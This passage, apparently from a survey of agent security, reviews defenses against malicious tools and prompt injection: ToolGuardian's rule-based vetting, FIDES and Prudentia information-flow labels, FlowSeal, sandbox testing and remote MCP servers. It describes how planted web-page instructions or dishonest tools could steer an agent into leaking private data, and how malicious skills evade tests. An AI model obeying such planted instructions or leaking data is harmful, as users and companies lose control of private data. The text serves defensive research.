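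*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) combines both kinds of behavioural check. In the first stage, vetting, the system rejects a tool, admits it with restrictions or a warning, or admits it freely. In the second, it allows or blocks each call based on the agent's current task. Both stages use explicit logical rules, such as one that rejects any tool that reads database records and also sends requests to outside servers. A program called a solver applies the rules to the known facts, so the same facts always lead to the same decision.

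The researchers tested vetting on eight harmless and eight malicious tools, adding one source of evidence at a time. The malicious tools were altered versions of real ones and kept the original descriptions.

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Harmless tools restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Plus system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
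| Plus effects in a mock environment | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Plus source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

With descriptions alone, the rules rejected as many harmless tools as malicious ones, so a rejection didn't help tell them apart. Also checking system calls eliminated all the mistaken rejections. Adding a mock environment, which imitates the outside services that a tool uses, exposed another malicious tool. The mock environment can show what a tool sends as well as where, which matters when a tool has a legitimate reason to contact a service but sends it too much data.

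With access to source code, the system caught one more malicious tool but also rejected two harmless ones. One was a terminal controller, which had to run programs and capture the screen to do its job. The system never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, so every honest developer in the test would have faced some inconvenience. With only 16 tools, a difference of one or two could easily be due to chance.

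For the second stage, suppose that the office assistant's task is to summarise some project notes and send the summary to a colleague. A policy for this task could produce these decisions:

| Call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `read_file(path="project/notes.txt")` | Allowed | The task requires project files |
| `read_file(path="private/passwords.txt")` | Refused | The task doesn't require passwords |
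| `run_command(command="show_status")` | Refused | The task doesn't require commands |
| `send_message(recipient="colleague", text=summary)` | Allowed | The policy permits this use of the notes |
| `send_message(recipient="stranger", text=summary)` | Refused | Private data would leave the company |

`read_file` and `send_message` each appear twice, with the same definition but different arguments. A name filter would have to treat both calls to each tool the same way.

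ToolGuardian also has rules about the order of calls, which address the composition problem. In one of its test cases, an agent reads records from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. The task permits each step, but the system blocks the sequence because the records could end up on an outside service. A policy writer can add an exception if the task is meant to send the records there.

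The system decided all 20 test scenarios correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as the researchers acknowledge, they designed the scenarios together with the rules. In a more informative test, they removed the rules about sequences from a simpler version of the system, which had also scored 20 out of 20. Without those rules, the simpler version still judged every single-call scenario correctly but wrongly allowed four of the eight sequences.

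### Tracking where data came from

ToolGuardian's rule about databases and GitHub assumes that the second call might contain data from the first. A more precise check tracks the data itself. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, FIDES, built at Microsoft. It gives every piece of data two labels, one listing who may read it and the other recording whether it came from a trusted source.

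When an agent combines several pieces of data, only people who may read all of them may read the result. If S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets of permitted readers, and R is the set of recipients, the agent may send the result only if:

R ⊆ S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ …

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chloe may read the project notes, and that Ben, Chloe and Dev may read the budget. The office assistant reads both files and writes a summary, which only Ben and Chloe may read:

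- `send_message(recipient="Ben", text=summary)` satisfies the rule.
- `send_message(recipient="Ana", text=summary)` breaks it, because Ana may not see the budget.

Ana is a colleague, so a rule that only kept data inside the company would have allowed the second call.

The label for trust works against planted instructions. Anything that an agent derives from untrusted data is itself untrusted, and the system can refuse consequential actions that an agent chose after reading such data. A simple version of this rule would make the assistant nearly useless after it had opened one web page. FIDES avoids much of the problem by not showing the page to the main model. If the user asks for a summary of a page to go to Ben, the task runs as follows:

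1. The main model calls `fetch_url`. The software stores the page as a variable and tells the model only the variable's name.
2. A second model, which has no tools, summarises the page. The software stores the summary as another variable.
3. The main model calls `send_message` with Ben as the recipient and the second variable as the text. The software inserts the summary just before the message goes out.

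A planted instruction could still distort the summary, but it can't change the recipient or cause another call because the main model never reads it.

Some tasks can't work this way. If a page lists jobs for the agent, the main model needs that information. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no or choosing from a fixed list, which gives an attacker much less room to influence the agent. When that isn't enough, the main model has to read the page, and the system then treats that model's later decisions as untrusted.

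In the AgentDojo benchmark, FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced suitable policies. Its guarantee comes from those policies and doesn't require a model to recognise an attack.

### Whether the system trusts the user

FIDES protects users from attackers, and this limits what it can do about capability misuse. Costa and colleagues assume that the user's messages and the tools' descriptions are trustworthy. A company that wants to stop its own employees from leaking files has to choose its rules with that in mind. A message can satisfy two conditions, namely that every recipient may read its content and that the agent chose to send it without relying on untrusted data. The system can require either condition or both:

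| What the agent has read | Recipient | Either condition is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user's request and internal notes | Permitted reader | Allowed | Allowed |
| The user's request and internal notes | Stranger | Allowed | Refused |
| An untrusted web page as well | Permitted reader | Allowed | Refused |
| An untrusted web page as well | Stranger | Refused | Refused |

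*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses the more permissive version. This version lets users share their own files when they mean to, which is reasonable for a personal assistant, but in the second row it also lets an employee send internal notes to a stranger. The strict version prevents this, but it also blocks a harmless message to a colleague once the agent has read a web page. A company worried about leaks by employees would only need to require that every recipient be a permitted reader.

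The two systems also assume that the tools work as they should. If `send_message` secretly sent a copy of each message to its developer, the check would still allow the call, because it covers only the permitted recipient. The sandbox is needed to detect the copy, so a company needs both kinds of check.

### How often the user has to step in

Refusing calls makes an agent less useful. Earlier studies found that systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer AgentDojo tasks. Kolluri and colleagues consider that comparison misleading, because the unprotected agents in those studies could do anything without asking, whereas many real agents ask the user before every consequential action. They therefore counted how many approvals each kind of agent needed in the tasks that it completed. These are the results with o3-mini, an older OpenAI model:

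| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only if the labels break a rule | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted data | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, which also tells the model the rules | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia is the researchers' extension of FIDES. Because the model has access to the rules, it can plan a way to finish the task without breaking them. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of ten separate calls. But a user who vouches for a malicious email has approved everything that follows from it.

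The experiment assumed that users would approve harmless calls and refuse attacks. Real users often approve whatever they are asked to approve, so asking less often may help mainly by getting them to read the remaining requests.

Another way to reduce unnecessary refusals is to examine the message itself. FlowSeal, a system in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), allows messages to trusted destinations and blocks those to untrusted ones. For other destinations, a separate language model can compare the message with the protected records. The system can then tell the agent to rewrite the message without the private data, or ask the data's owner for consent. The office assistant could ask a supplier about a delivery after reading internal notes, which a simple flow rule would forbid. However, the decision again depends on a language model's interpretation of text, which can be wrong.

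Without such a comparison, restrictions accumulate during a session, as they do under the simple flow rule. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) calls this "label explosion" and attributes it to the unsolved problem of working out which inputs influenced which part of a model's answer.

Labels can also miss information. An agent might read a private file and contact a supplier only if the file shows that a project has gone ahead. The message may contain nothing from the file, but the supplier could infer from receiving it that the project has gone ahead. FIDES doesn't prevent this kind of indirect disclosure. Costa and colleagues explain that preventing it would mean forbidding nearly every publicly visible action after an agent has read anything private.

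### Behaviour that no test triggers

Data-flow rules rely on honest tools, and a sandbox shows only what a tool does during the test. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that a malicious skill may act only after a delay, or only with certain inputs, credentials or services. They ran each skill once, and a second run might have gone differently. Aonzo, Francillon and colleagues note in *Evasive Intelligence* (2026) that malware has long behaved differently when observed.

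Ordinary software can also be hard to test. Tan and colleagues found something to run in 91 of their 100 repositories, but only 35 of those completed even a basic scan. Of the rest, 19 could not be built, 31 did not start properly, and 6 failed or timed out during a call. Rejecting everything that failed to run would have excluded most of these popular projects, and accepting the failures would have meant approving them without a test.

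The tests also avoid the most dangerous actions. The scanner that Tan and colleagues built skips tools whose names or descriptions suggest that they delete, write, install or run something. This protects the test environment and any outside accounts, but it leaves some of the potentially most harmful tools untested. Because a word filter partly determines which tools are tested, the scanner is also subject to that filter's mistakes. Reading the source code can reveal behaviour that no test triggered, but it also produces more false alarms, as in the ToolGuardian experiment.

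### Services on someone else's computer

A screener can't sandbox a remote service, because the service's code runs on the provider's machine. Testing from the outside is still useful, and Padilla found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting by testing 414 public MCP servers this way. But such a test shows only what a server replies and how long it takes, so it can't reveal whether the server also keeps a copy of the user's data.

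Running a public copy of the server's code in a sandbox doesn't fully solve this problem. As Padilla notes, the live server may run an older or newer version than the public copy, or its operator may have configured it differently. Remote servers also disappear quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in one round of measurements, 41.6% were gone about three days later.

Checks on individual calls still work with remote services, because the user's own software can inspect the arguments before anything leaves the machine. For example, it can refuse to send a private file to a translation service. But once the software sends a file, it can't control what the service does with it.

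A model provider that screens an operator's tools is in a weaker position. Its model writes every call, so the provider could withhold one with a forbidden argument. But the operator's software runs the tools and returns the results, so the provider can't confirm that a call did what the provider would expect from its arguments, or that a file labelled as public is public.

### Writing the rules and paying for the checks

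Somebody has to decide which data is private, who may read it and what each task requires. Ravindran and Deochake found that the solver took almost no time compared with the rest of their system. Defining terms, writing rules, adding exceptions and checking the results took more effort. They also warn that a system's decisions can be consistent but wrong, because it applies a mistaken rule as reliably as a good one.

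A company with hundreds of tools may not be able to label them all before it starts using the checks. *APPA* (2026) proposes a system that accepts unlabelled tools and lets the company add labels gradually. This makes the checks easier to adopt, but the company still has to decide how far to trust a tool until it is labelled.

Sandbox testing delays approval. In the study by Truong-Le and colleagues, a test could take five minutes, and the language models typically took nearly two more to produce a verdict. At five minutes per test, checking the 3,657 releases that Schipper's index received on an average day would require about 13 sandboxes running around the clock, in addition to the graphics processors for the models. The lighter scan by Tan and colleagues typically took 3.2 seconds, so one machine could check the same releases in a little over three hours, but it would reveal much less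 about each one.

Checking individual calls adds overhead every time an agent acts. Ravindran and Deochake also tried a language model in place of the solver, and it used about 2,700 input tokens and 590 output tokens per decision. An agent that made 50 calls would need about 167,000 extra tokens and would have to wait for a verdict before each call. With written rules, most of the overhead comes before the agent starts work.
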